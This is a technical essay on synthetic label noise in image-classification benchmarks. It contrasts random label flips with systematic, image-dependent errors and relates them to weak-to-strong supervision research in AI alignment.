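# Uniform label noise and systematic supervisor error in vision robustness benchmarks

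## Label noise, vision benchmarks and weak supervisors

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "ship". It learns from labeled images, and in practice some of the labels are wrong. Paid annotators misjudge pictures, and programs that collect images from the web copy labels from nearby text, which may not describe the image. Researchers call these errors label noise and have studied how to learn despite them since the 1980s. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites error rates between 8.0 and 38.5 percent for real-world datasets.

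Some of that literature shows that networks can train on a large number of wrong labels and still classify new images well. Whether this finding extends to a capable model trained on a less capable judge's labels depends on the kind of wrong labels used in the experiments.

### The standard experiment

Nobody can count the wrong labels in a dataset without knowing the right ones. Experimenters therefore start with a dataset whose labels they trust and make some of those labels wrong on purpose. They usually choose small datasets. MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, with 500 training images in each. An image's trusted label is called its clean label, although its correctness is only assumed.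 Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, acknowledge that CIFAR-10 may contain some mislabelled images but point out that the share is far below the amounts of noise that researchers add.

Take CIFAR-10 and a noise rate of 40 percent, the noise rate being the share of training labels that differ from the clean label. The experimenter gives wrong labels to 20,000 of the 50,000 training images and leaves the pictures alone. The network then trains on all 50,000 images with their noisy labels (the noisy label is simply the one the learner receives, right or wrong), and nothing in the data marks which are the spoiled ones. Afterwards the experimenter runs the finished network on the 10,000 test images, whose labels have stayed as they were, and computes

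$$\text{clean test accuracy} = \frac{\text{test images whose predicted class equals the clean label}}{\text{all test images}}.$$

Comparing this network with a second one of the same design, trained on the clean labels, shows how much the noise reduced accuracy. Repeating the procedure at 20, 60 and 80 percent noise gives a curve of accuracy against noise rate.

In this literature, a network or training method is robust if its clean test accuracy stays high as the noise rate rises. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) used the word this way in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, and distinguished it from resistance to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a trained network. A network that stays accurate despite thousands of wrong training labels may still misclassify a picture after a change too small for a person to notice.

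Results on label noise depend on the details of the set-up. Rolnick and colleagues reached over 90 percent accuracy on MNIST with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, but they added the bad examples to an intact set of good ones. Most benchmarks replace labels instead, so every increase in noise also removes correct labels. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues showed that a network can fit an entire training set whatever share of its labels is corrupt, and that it then does poorly on test images. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) cite the two results together to warn that a small change in an artificial noise distribution can produce findings that seem to contradict each other.

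### What the chance of a wrong label depends on

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its clean label, $\tilde y$ is its noisy label and $K$ is the number of classes. Researchers classify label noise by what the probability of a flip may depend on. Two imaginary CIFAR-10 pictures of cats show the differences. One is ordinary and sharp, and the other is so blurred that the cat looks like a dog.

Under symmetric noise, also called uniform noise, neither the class nor the picture makes any difference. Every label flips with the same probability $\delta$, and a flipped label lands on each of the other classes with equal chance:

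$$P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i, x) = \begin{cases} 1-\delta & \text{if } j = i,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\delta}{K-1} & \text{if } j \neq i. \end{cases}$$

With ten classes and $\delta = 0.4$, each cat keeps the label "cat" with probability 0.6 and receives each of the nine wrong labels with probability about 0.044, so the blurred cat is no more likely to be labeled "dog" than "ship".

Nominal noise rates are not always comparable between papers, because some experimenters draw the replacement label from all classes, including the true one. On CIFAR-10, a nominal rate of 40 percent then produces only 36 percent wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues exclude the true class, so $\delta$ is the exact noise rate for any number of classes. The formula above follows their convention.

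Class-conditional noise lets the flip depend on the true class and on nothing else about the image:

$$P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i, x) = T_{ij}.$$

Row $i$ of the transition matrix $T$ gives the probability that an image of class $i$ receives each label, so each row sums to one. Symmetric noise is the special case in which every diagonal entry of $T$ is $1-\delta$ and all other entries are equal. Many papers call the noise "asymmetric" when some wrong labels are more likely than others, for instance when trucks are mislabeled as automobiles. If the row for cats puts 0.6 on "cat" and 0.4 on "dog", the noise is more realistic than if cats were labeled as ships, but sharp and blurred images of cats are still equally likely to be mislabeled.

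Instance-dependent noise removes that last restriction and gives every image a table of its own:

$$P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i, x) = T_{ij}(x).$$

Under instance-dependent label noise, a sharp image of a cat might be labelled "dog" with probability 0.05 and a blurred one with probability 0.75. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) lower the contrast of a CIFAR-10 dog until the fur, snout and ears disappear, leaving a silhouette that could pass for a black cat. A labeller who writes "cat" has made an understandable mistake and would probably repeat it on similar images.

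Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that half of all cat pictures are blurred:

| Noise | Flip may depend on | Sharp cat becomes "dog" | Blurred cat becomes "dog" | Wrong labels among all cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | nothing | 4.4% | 4.4% | 40% |
| Class-conditional | true class | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Instance-dependent | true class and image | 5% | 75% | 40% |

The last two rows have the same noise rate and the same average transition matrix, so those two statistics can't distinguish them. The instance-dependent noise labels 40 percent of all cats "dog" and leaves 60 percent unchanged, which matches the cat row of the class-conditional matrix. But the training sets differ considerably in which cats are mislabeled. Under class-conditional noise, most blurred cats are still labeled "cat", while under instance-dependent noise, three out of four are labeled "dog".

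Instance-dependent noise can fall on easy images as well as difficult ones. For example, flipping the labels of all images with a bright upper left corner would qualify. One common method determines label flips by projecting an image's features onto randomly drawn vectors. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) remark in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* that noise of this kind may imitate experts' mistakes poorly. The narrower term hard-image noise is therefore useful for instance-dependent noise whose errors fall mostly on difficult or ambiguous images.

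Human labeling mistakes depend on the image. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR training images. In the CIFAR-10N dataset, all three workers assigned to an image agreed on its label for 60 percent of the images. The wrong labels were concentrated among classes that look alike, and statistical tests showed that the errors depended on the image in a way no single transition matrix could express.

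### Why experimenters flip labels at random

The most obvious reason random flips are popular, even though real errors look like this, is that they are easy to generate. Symmetric noise takes a random number generator and a few lines of code. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues had to collect about 800,000 human judgements on 212,588 images to get wrong labels of the kind that web searches produce and to know exactly which ones were wrong.

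Control over the noise level matters just as much, because a researcher who wants to know how accuracy falls between 20 and 80 percent noise needs datasets that differ only in noise level. Large collections with natural errors, such as Clothing1M (a million pictures of clothes from online shops) and WebVision (2.4 million pictures from web searches), each have a single fixed noise level, which nobody has verified for most of the images. Gu and colleagues say this is why most research on label noise relies on simulation.

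Random flips also make the mathematics tractable. If one matrix $T$ holds for every image, then the labels a network observes relate to the clean labels through

$$P(\tilde y = j \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} T_{ij}\,P(y = i \mid x).$$

A network trained on noisy labels estimates the left-hand side. If $T$ is known and invertible, one can solve for the clean probabilities on the right. With ten classes, $T$ has 90 free parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labels from which to estimate them. Under instance-dependent noise, each image may add 90 unknowns but usually has only one label. The problem can't be solved without further assumptions, which is why Song and colleagues, in a survey of 62 training methods, still described instance-dependent noise as little explored because it is so complex to model.

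Papers since then have relied less on random flips but still use them. *GAMR* (2026), which proposes a new training method, tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with symmetric and asymmetric flips, and on several datasets with natural errors. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) combines symmetric noise at 20, 50 and 80 percent with instance-dependent noise at 20 to 50 percent, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) uses the human labels of Wei and colleagues alongside synthetic ones. Ma and colleagues keep symmetric noise in their medical benchmark as a controlled and familiar baseline. The field's best-known claims of robustness, including those of Rolnick and colleagues, rest on noise that does not depend on the image.

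### Weak supervisors and strong students

The concern with systematic supervisor error comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. People now train models partly by judging their outputs. If models become more capable than their judges, the judges will get some cases wrong, presumably the difficult ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, proposed studying this situation in advance by using a small model in place of the human judge.

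Burns and colleagues train three models. A small pretrained model learns a task from correct labels and becomes the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains on those labels. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, and its accuracy, the strong ceiling, indicates what the large model can do without the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues worked mainly with language models, on text classification, chess puzzles and predicting human preferences. Later researchers adopted the pipeline, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes, and some have applied it to images.

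The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}.$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 percent of test cases, the student on 75 percent and the ceiling model on 85 percent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 25 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels did no harm, 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means that it is worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports negative values for 11 of 19 types of image corruption. The PGR doesn't show the size of the gap, so the underlying accuracies are also useful. For example, accuracies of 60, 63 and 65 percent also give a PGR of 0.6, but the student has gained only three points.

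In label-noise terms, the supervisor's predictions are noisy labels, and their noise rate is the supervisor's error rate on the examples it labels. A supervisor with 60 percent accuracy on those examples produces a dataset with 40 percent noise. The benchmark's control network, trained on clean labels, corresponds to the strong ceiling. One could also compute a PGR for a network trained on randomly flipped labels, and it would often be high.

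That number would be hard to interpret, however, because anyone who flips 40 percent of the labels at random must first know the correct label of every image, including the hardest, and then corrupts labels without regard to difficulty. Wei and colleagues describe symmetric noise as the work of labellers who maliciously assign random labels. A weak supervisor makes mistakes because it lacks ability. For example, it labels sharp images of cats correctly and blurred ones as dogs. This is a systematic error, one that a labeller repeats on the same kind of input, so the input predicts it. A student that can recognise that kind of input can learn the error along with everything else. Burns and colleagues wrote that the errors in their weak labels are instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

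If the noise rate alone decided the outcome, vision benchmarks with random label flips would already show how well a strong model learns from a supervisor that fails on the hard cases, since the two settings can have the same noise rate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that a supervisor's overall error need not decide the outcome for students that learn linearly, with mistakes measured by squared error. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both cases, but the student ends with an error of 3 when the large errors lie outside what it can represent and 6 when they lie inside. The theorem does not cover deep image classifiers, which are not linear learners, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments that hold the noise rate fixed and change which images have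 the wrong labels.

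## When wrong labels average out

Randomly flipped labels do little damage because they scatter over many classes. At 40 percent symmetric noise, "cat" is still by far the most common label for sharp pictures of cats, so a network that learns the most common label learns "cat".

The same holds for pictures that are less clear. Let $p_k(x) = P(y = k \mid x)$ be the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $k$, and let $\tilde p_k(x)$ be the probability that its noisy label is $k$. With $K$ classes and flip rate $\delta$, an image can end up with label $k$ in two ways. Either it belongs to class $k$ and escapes the flip, which happens with probability $1-\delta$, or it belongs to another class and the flip lands on $k$, which happens with probability $\delta/(K-1)$. Adding the two gives

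$$\tilde p_k(x) = (1-\delta)\,p_k(x) + \frac{\delta}{K-1}\bigl(1-p_k(x)\bigr) = p_k(x)\left(1 - \frac{\delta K}{K-1}\right) + \frac{\delta}{K-1}.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it drops out when we compare two classes:

$$\tilde p_k(x) - \tilde p_j(x) = \left(1 - \frac{\delta K}{K-1}\right)\bigl(p_k(x) - p_j(x)\bigr).$$

As long as the factor in brackets is positive, the noise preserves the ranking of the classes, so the class most likely to be correct is also the most likely noisy label. The factor reaches zero at $\delta = (K-1)/K$, which is 50 percent for two classes, 90 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. Every label is then equally likely, whatever the picture shows. At higher noise levels the ranking reverses. With ten classes and 95 percent noise, a sharp picture of a cat gets the label "cat" with probability 0.05 and each wrong label with probability 0.106.

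Noise below the limit still shrinks the lead of the correct label. At 80 percent noise and ten classes, the lead falls to one ninth of its noise-free size, with "cat" at 20 percent and each wrong label at 8.9 percent. Chance fluctuations in an observed share shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead one ninth as large takes roughly 81 times as many labels. Noise also lowers the network's confidence. A network that reproduced the noisy probabilities faithfully would give an unmistakable cat a probability of only 20 percent. Clean test accuracy does not reflect this drop, because it counts only whether the top class is correct.

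### One wrong class instead of nine

The 90 percent limit requires the flips to spread over all nine wrong classes. If every flipped cat becomes a dog, a sharp cat has the label "cat" with probability $1-\delta$ and "dog" with probability $\delta$, and the two tie at 50 percent. More generally, if the flips divide evenly among $s$ wrong classes, the correct label leads while $1-\delta > \delta/s$, that is, while

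$$\delta < \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) calls this limit the tipping point. With a thousand classes and uniform flips, the correct label remains the most common up to 99.9 percent noise. When flips go to one fixed wrong class, the tipping point is 50 percent regardless of the number of classes.

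Oyen and colleagues also ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, flipping labels to the one, two or five classes whose pictures looked most similar on average. They used a 32-layer ResNet, a standard design for image classification. The accuracies below come from training with CleanLab, which removes suspect labels before training.

| Wrong classes per true class | Tipping point | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
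|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 83% | 88.9% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 50.7% |

In the first two rows, accuracy drops most where the noise rate crosses the tipping point. An accuracy of 4.5 percent is below the 10 percent expected from guessing, as one would expect if the network had learned the wrong class that most of the images are labeled with. The last entry in the table is just below its tipping point, but accuracy has already fallen a long way. There, 20 percent of the labels are correct and each of the five wrong classes accounts for 16 percent, a margin that is apparently too small for the network to learn the correct class reliably from 50,000 images.

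These limits assume that each picture clearly belongs to one class. Ambiguous pictures can tip sooner when flip rates differ between classes. Take a picture that is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4. If a quarter of cats become "dog" and dogs never change, its noisy label is "cat" with probability only 0.45. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, cite a formula that Lugosi published in 1992 for two classes with flip rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both below one half. A learner that ignores the noise can end up with an error as large as the lowest achievable error times

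$$1 + \frac{2|\alpha-\beta|}{1-2\max(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

Rates of 30 and 10 percent give a factor of 2. But if all the pictures are unambiguous, the lowest achievable error is zero, so doubling it has no effect.

### The experiments of 2017

The experiments of Rolnick and colleagues fit this arithmetic closely. For each clean example, they added $\alpha$ noisy ones, whose labels they drew uniformly from all classes, including the correct one. On CIFAR-10 they went up to $\alpha = 10$, where an average of two labels in every eleven were correct and each wrong class had one. A 101-layer ResNet trained on this mixture still reached about 85 percent accuracy on the test images.

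In the MNIST runs with $\alpha = 100$, 11 of every 101 labels were correct and each wrong class had 10. A four-layer convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters, reached over 90 percent accuracy, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached about 40 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the highest $\alpha$ tested was 5. At that level, an 18-layer ResNet had the correct class among its five best guesses for about 70 percent of the test images.

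In this design the noise rate is

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K},$$

which stays below $(K-1)/K$ however large $\alpha$ becomes. The correct label always has the lead, so the uniform runs could never cross the limit. What they established is how small a lead can suffice: on MNIST, 10.9 percent of labels against 9.9.

In the main runs, Rolnick and colleagues also repeated each image, once with its correct label and every other time with a random one, so the correct label tended to be the most common even for a single image. To check whether this mattered, they took 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST digits and drew the noisy examples either from the same digits or from the rest of the dataset. The results were nearly identical.

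Their explanation of the robustness is that errors cancel during training. A network learns in small steps, each computed from a batch of examples, 128 in most of these runs. Within a batch, random labels pull the network towards different classes and mostly offset one another, while the correct labels, slightly more frequent, pull the same way. Larger batches should then help, and they did when Rolnick and colleagues varied the batch size from 32 to 256. They also imitated an infinitely large batch by training without noisy labels and adding the average effect of the noise to the training loss:

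$$-\log \hat y_{\text{correct}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat y_k,$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. The second term is smallest when all classes have equal probability, so it lowers the network's confidence without favouring any wrong class. The accuracy of a small network trained on MNIST in this way did not fall as $\alpha$ grew.

Noisier labels require more data to reach the same accuracy. Reaching 90 percent on MNIST took about 2,000 clean labels at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. Including the noisy labels, the training sets held 22,000 and 510,000 examples, a 23-fold increase. The square-root rule predicts a similar increase. The correct label's lead over each wrong one is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so the number of examples should grow by a factor of $(51/11)^2$, or about 21. Two points read off a curve are a weak test,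 but they suggest that the main drawback of uniform noise is the need for a larger dataset.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favours particular wrong classes, but only on MNIST, with a four-layer convolutional network and 20 noisy labels for each clean one. They gradually made one wrong class more common until it was as frequent as the correct class, and scaled the remaining classes in between. In one version the most frequent wrong labels were the digits most easily confused with the correct one, in another they were the digits least easily confused with it, and in a third the order was random. In all three, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong class was almost as frequent as the correct one. Favouring easily confused digits reduced accuracy slightly less than a random order did.

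This result agrees with the majority argument and shows that moderately skewed noise can be harmless. It is much weaker evidence about hard images, because a scrawled 4 was no more likely than a neat one to be mislabeled as a 9. Writers on AI alignment have nonetheless used the paper in arguments about human supervision.

Another run varied which pictures carried the random labels. When the noisy examples added to CIFAR-10 were pictures from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and when they were pure static, it did not fall appreciably. Wrong labels on pictures unlike the test images have little effect on how the network classifies the test images.

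### The proof for symmetric noise

The formula for $\tilde p_k$ describes what an ideal learner could recover, and a real network might fall short of it. Priebe and colleagues proved in 2022 that certain deep networks reach this ideal as the amount of data grows. A consistent learner's estimates of the label probabilities converge to the true ones as the data increase, so if it is trained on noisy labels, they converge to the noisy probabilities. Symmetric noise below $(K-1)/K$ preserves the ranking of the classes, so by choosing the top class the learner ends up with the same answers as the best possible classifier trained on clean labels. Earlier theorems had shown that some deep networks are consistent, including networks with more parameters than training examples if the training procedure is set up suitably.

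The learner doesn't need the noise rate or any special method for handling noise. Priebe and colleagues use for comparison a 2020 guarantee that covered networks with one hidden layer only up to a noise rate of $1/(4(K-1))$ for $K$ classes, which is less than 3 percent for ten classes.

They then trained ordinary convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at fourteen symmetric noise rates between 0 and 100 percent. Accuracy declined very slowly until the noise approached 90 percent and then collapsed. When each wrong label named the next class in the list, accuracy held up until the noise reached about 50 percent. So the predicted limits appear in practice, even though nothing in the experiments forced the networks to be consistent.

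Training lasted three passes through MNIST and ten through CIFAR-10. Keeping it this short may have helped, because a network that trains for longer can memorise individual wrong labels. The theorem concerns unlimited data and symmetric noise. For other kinds of noise, Priebe and colleagues conjecture that methods that use the noisy data to estimate the pattern of errors will do better than methods that ignore the noise.

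### The condition for a single image

The limits of 90 and 50 percent come from the same requirement, that the correct label must remain more likely to be assigned than any other label. Symmetric noise has the same flip rate for every image, so the requirement holds for all images or for none. If the noise is instance-dependent, the requirement can hold for sharp images of cats and fail for blurred ones.

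The case of two classes is the simplest. Let image $x$ flip with probability $\rho(x)$, whichever class it belongs to. Then

$$\tilde p_1(x) - \tfrac12 = \bigl(1 - 2\rho(x)\bigr)\bigl(p_1(x) - \tfrac12\bigr).$$

If $\rho(x)$ is below one half, both sides have the same sign as $p_1(x) - \tfrac12$ and the best answer for that image does not change. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), following their preprint *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), proved that the best classifier is unaffected when this holds for every image, even if the noise rate varies between images. For example, the labels of blurred cats could flip 45 percent of the time and those of sharp cats 1 percent, and a learner with enough data would still classify both correctly.

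Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, extended the analysis to any number of classes and allowed the condition to fail for some images. They measure how much the noisy labels reveal about an image by its relative signal strength,

$$\mathcal M(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde p_i(x) - \tilde p_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x) - p_j(x)},$$

with $0/0$ counted as infinite. The numerator is the top noisy label's lead over class $j$, the denominator is the corresponding lead under clean labels, and the minimum picks out the rival for which the ratio is worst. If an image certainly belongs to the second of three classes and its noisy labels have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the strength is 0.3. If the most likely noisy label is wrong, the strength is zero. Symmetric noise gives every image the same strength, $1 - \delta K/(K-1)$ (leaving aside images for which all classes are equally likely),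 which is the factor from the first derivation.

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images may have a signal strength at or below some value $\kappa$, and the learner has $n$ noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any learning method, there is a problem of this description on which its expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt n}\right).$$

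The $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of". More data shrinks the second term but not the first. They also prove that a learner which ignores the noise and fits the noisy labels as well as it can has excess error of at most $\varepsilon$ plus a similar shrinking term, provided it can represent the best classifier for the noisy labels. So without extra information, no method can do much better in the worst case.

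Their experiment suggests that the correct label often remains the most common one despite ordinary human errors. They fitted a linear classifier to features from a network pretrained without labels, took no precautions against noise, and reported the best results at the time on the challenge built from the human CIFAR labels of Wei and colleagues. This is consistent with most images satisfying the condition, although good features may partly explain the result.

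A trained model acting as supervisor normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so its flip probability for any one picture is 0 or 1, and labeling the picture again won't average out an error. Errors can cancel only across pictures that the student treats as alike. For example, a student that groups blurred cats together will learn the supervisor's most common label for them.

A wrong majority label also raises the expected error more on some images than on others. Choosing "dog" raises it by only 10 percentage points on a picture that is a cat with probability 0.55 and a dog with probability 0.45, but by 100 points on a picture that is certainly a cat. This helps explain a result from Oyen and colleagues, who generated points in a plane from ten overlapping classes and flipped labels in different regions. The most damaging flips gave the points farthest from any class boundary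 their next most plausible label, and accuracy fell significantly at noise rates of only 10 and 20 percent.

Errors on inherently ambiguous images therefore do fairly little harm. Errors on images that have a definite class but confuse the labeller can do as much harm as errors on easy images, and an image benchmark counts both in full because it scores each image against a single clean label.

### One noise rate, three outcomes

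A small example separates the effect of clustered label errors from the effect of the noise rate. The training set has 500 cats and 500 dogs, and in each class 400 images are clear and 100 are hard. There are always 200 wrong labels, split evenly between cats and dogs. The learner sorts the images into clear cats, hard cats, clear dogs and hard dogs, and gives each group its most common label. The test images come in the same proportions and have clean labels.

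| Case | Wrong labels among 800 clear images | Wrong labels among 200 hard images | Groups with a correct majority | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Errors spread evenly | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | all | 100% |
| (b) Errors mostly on hard images | 20 (2.5%) | 180 (90%) | clear only | 80% |
| (c) Errors moderately clustered | 110 (13.75%) | 90 (45%) | all | 100% |

All three training sets have 20 percent noise. In case (b) the learner labels every hard cat "dog" and every hard dog "cat", so it gets every hard test image wrong, a fifth of the test set. In case (c) a hard image is more than three times as likely as a clear one to have a wrong label, but accuracy is still perfect. Clustering lowers accuracy when it makes the wrong label the majority, which happens here once more than 100 of the 200 errors fall on hard images. Real images vary continuously in difficulty, so accuracy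 on a benchmark would decline more gradually.

The example assumes ample data. Suppose each hard image in case (c) had independently received a wrong label with probability 0.45. "Dog" would be the majority label in about 13 percent of datasets with 100 hard cats, but in fewer than one in a thousand datasets with 1,000 hard cats. In case (b), more data if anything makes the problem worse, because the wrong majority becomes more certain.

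It also assumes that the learner can tell the groups apart. Suppose instead that it can tell cats from dogs but not hard pictures from clear ones. In case (b), 400 of the 500 cats are labelled "cat", so the learner applies "cat" to all of them. It does the same for dogs and scores 100 percent. Recognising hard images as a separate group allows the learner to reproduce the errors on them, so the outcome at a fixed noise rate depends on the learner as well as the labels.

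### What noisy labels cannot reveal

It is impossible to tell from a noisy dataset's labels alone whether the correct label has the majority in every group. In case (b), the hard cats have 90 "dog" labels and 10 "cat" labels, but a group of 100 dogs with 10 percent noise would have the same counts.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, use this kind of coincidence in a proof. In a version of their construction with convenient numbers, a dataset contains 600 blurred pictures, 300 labelled "cat" and 300 labelled "dog". In one scenario, 400 of the pictures are cats, and a quarter of those cats are labelled "dog". In the other, 400 are dogs, and a quarter of those dogs are labelled "cat". Both scenarios produce 300 labels of each kind, but the best answer for a blurred picture is "cat" in the first and "dog" in the second. A learner cannot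 determine from noisy labels alone which scenario produced them.

From this they derive a lower bound that does not shrink as the dataset grows. If an image's two flip rates, from cat to dog and from dog to cat, can add up to as much as $\rho$, then for every learning method there is a case in which its expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least $\rho/16$. The bound holds even if some images of each class are beyond doubt. Such images let researchers estimate the flip rates when noise depends only on the class, but knowing how often sharp cats are labeled "dog" does not help with blurred cats if their flip rate is different.

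The missing information has to come from outside the noisy labels, either as an assumption about how the errors arise or as a set of trustworthy labels. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) uses trustworthy labels for two-class problems such as diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Software extracts labels for a large collection from medical records, and experts check a small subset, which gives each checked image both a noisy and a clean label. The method uses the subset to estimate how the two flip rates vary with the image, and the large collection to estimate the probability of each noisy label given the image. Together these estimates indicate the best label for many of the unchecked images. For images too close to the decision boundary, either experts provide more labels or the method assigns provisional ones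 that preserve the uncertainty. The method depends on experts being able to label the hard images correctly.

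## How benchmarks make errors depend on the image

Generating instance-dependent noise requires deciding, for each image, whether to change its label and what to change it to. In symmetric noise, both decisions are random. Existing instance-dependent generators let the image influence one or both, but only some put most of the errors on hard images.

### Random rates and random directions

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, published the generator that Ma and colleagues had in mind when they doubted that random projections could imitate experts. It first draws a flip rate $q_i$ for every image from a normal distribution whose mean is the target noise rate and whose standard deviation is 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. It also draws, for every class $y$, a set of random weight vectors $w_{y,j}$, one for each possible label $j$. Multiplying the image by the weights of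 its own class gives a score for each wrong label, and the scores determine how the flips divide:

$$P(\tilde y = j \mid y, x_i) = \begin{cases} 1-q_i & \text{if } j = y,\\[4pt] q_i\,\dfrac{\exp(x_i\cdot w_{y,j})}{\sum_{k\neq y}\exp(x_i\cdot w_{y,k})} & \text{if } j\neq y. \end{cases}$$

A random number generator sets each image's flip rate without using the picture. At a target of 40 percent, about 95 percent of the images get a rate between 20 and 60 percent, but the average is the same for sharp photos of cats as for blurred ones. Each image also receives only one label, so a learner cannot distinguish these varying rates from a constant rate of 40 percent.

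The image influences which wrong label it receives, but only through random weights unrelated to which classes look alike, so a blurred cat may well become a "ship". The flips also spread less than the formula suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and if these run from 0 to 1, the two highest scores are typically more than 5 apart, which sends over 99 percent of an image's flips to a single wrong class. For images whose flips go mostly to the same wrong class, the tipping point is therefore about 50 percent noise.

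Ma and colleagues replace the random directions in their medical benchmark with a classifier's predictions. They train the classifier on the clean test set, run it on the training images, remove the probability it gives to the true class and rescale the rest to sum to one. A mislabeled skin lesion that resembles one particular other condition now usually receives that condition's label. But the flip rates still come from the same normal distribution, so textbook cases are mislabeled as often as doubtful ones. Both generators satisfy the definition of instance-dependent noise, but neither produces hard-image noise in the narrow sense.

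### Choosing images that are easy to confuse

A more direct approach ties the flip rate to how close an image lies to the boundary between classes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, define such a family for two classes. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ belongs to class 1, and let $\tau_{1,0}(x)$ be the chance that an image of class 1 receives label 0. Their condition is

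$$\tau_{1,0}(x) \le c_1\,[1-\eta(x)]^{1+c_2} \quad\text{whenever } \eta(x) \ge \tfrac12 + t_0,$$

with a mirror-image condition for class 0. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive and $t_0$ lies between 0 and one half. With $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and $t_0 = 0.2$, an image that belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9 may flip at most 1 percent of the time, and one with probability 0.7 at most 9 percent. Between 0.3 and 0.7 any flip rate is allowed, including 100 percent. An older assumption, boundary-consistent noise, required the flip rate itself to fall steadily with distance from the boundary, while Zhang and colleagues require this only of the ceiling, and only away from the boundary.

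"Hard" means ambiguous here. If a picture certainly shows a cat, $\eta(x)$ is 1 and the ceiling is zero, so the condition rules out any mistake on it, however confusing a labeller finds it. Taken literally, the condition excludes errors on pictures with a definite class, which are the errors that reduce test accuracy most. In practice nobody knows $\eta(x)$ for a photograph, so experimenters have to substitute a trained network's probabilities, which can be spread across classes even when the picture's class is not in doubt.

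Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, use a network's uncertainty openly. They train a classifier on the clean labels for $T$ passes through the data and record, after each pass, the probability $S^t_{i,k}$ that it gives to class $k$ for image $i$. They then average over the whole of training and look for the strongest wrong class:

$$S_{i,k} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} S^t_{i,k}, \qquad N(x_i) = \max_{k\neq y_i} S_{i,k}.$$

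The images with the highest scores $N(x_i)$ receive the label of that strongest wrong class, and all other labels stay the same. For 20 percent noise on CIFAR-10, the 10,000 highest-scoring images get new labels.

The averaging matters because the network trains on the clean labels of the same images it scores, and by the end it classifies nearly all of them correctly. Hard images are the ones that take longer to learn. Suppose training lasts ten passes and a blurred cat has a "dog" probability of 0.8 after each of the first four and 0.05 after each of the other six. Its score is 0.35. A sharp cat with a "dog" probability of 0.3 after the first pass and 0.01 after each of the rest scores 0.039. The score counts only the most probable wrong class, so an image whose wrong-class probability is spread over nine classes ranks below one that the network repeatedly classifies as a dog.

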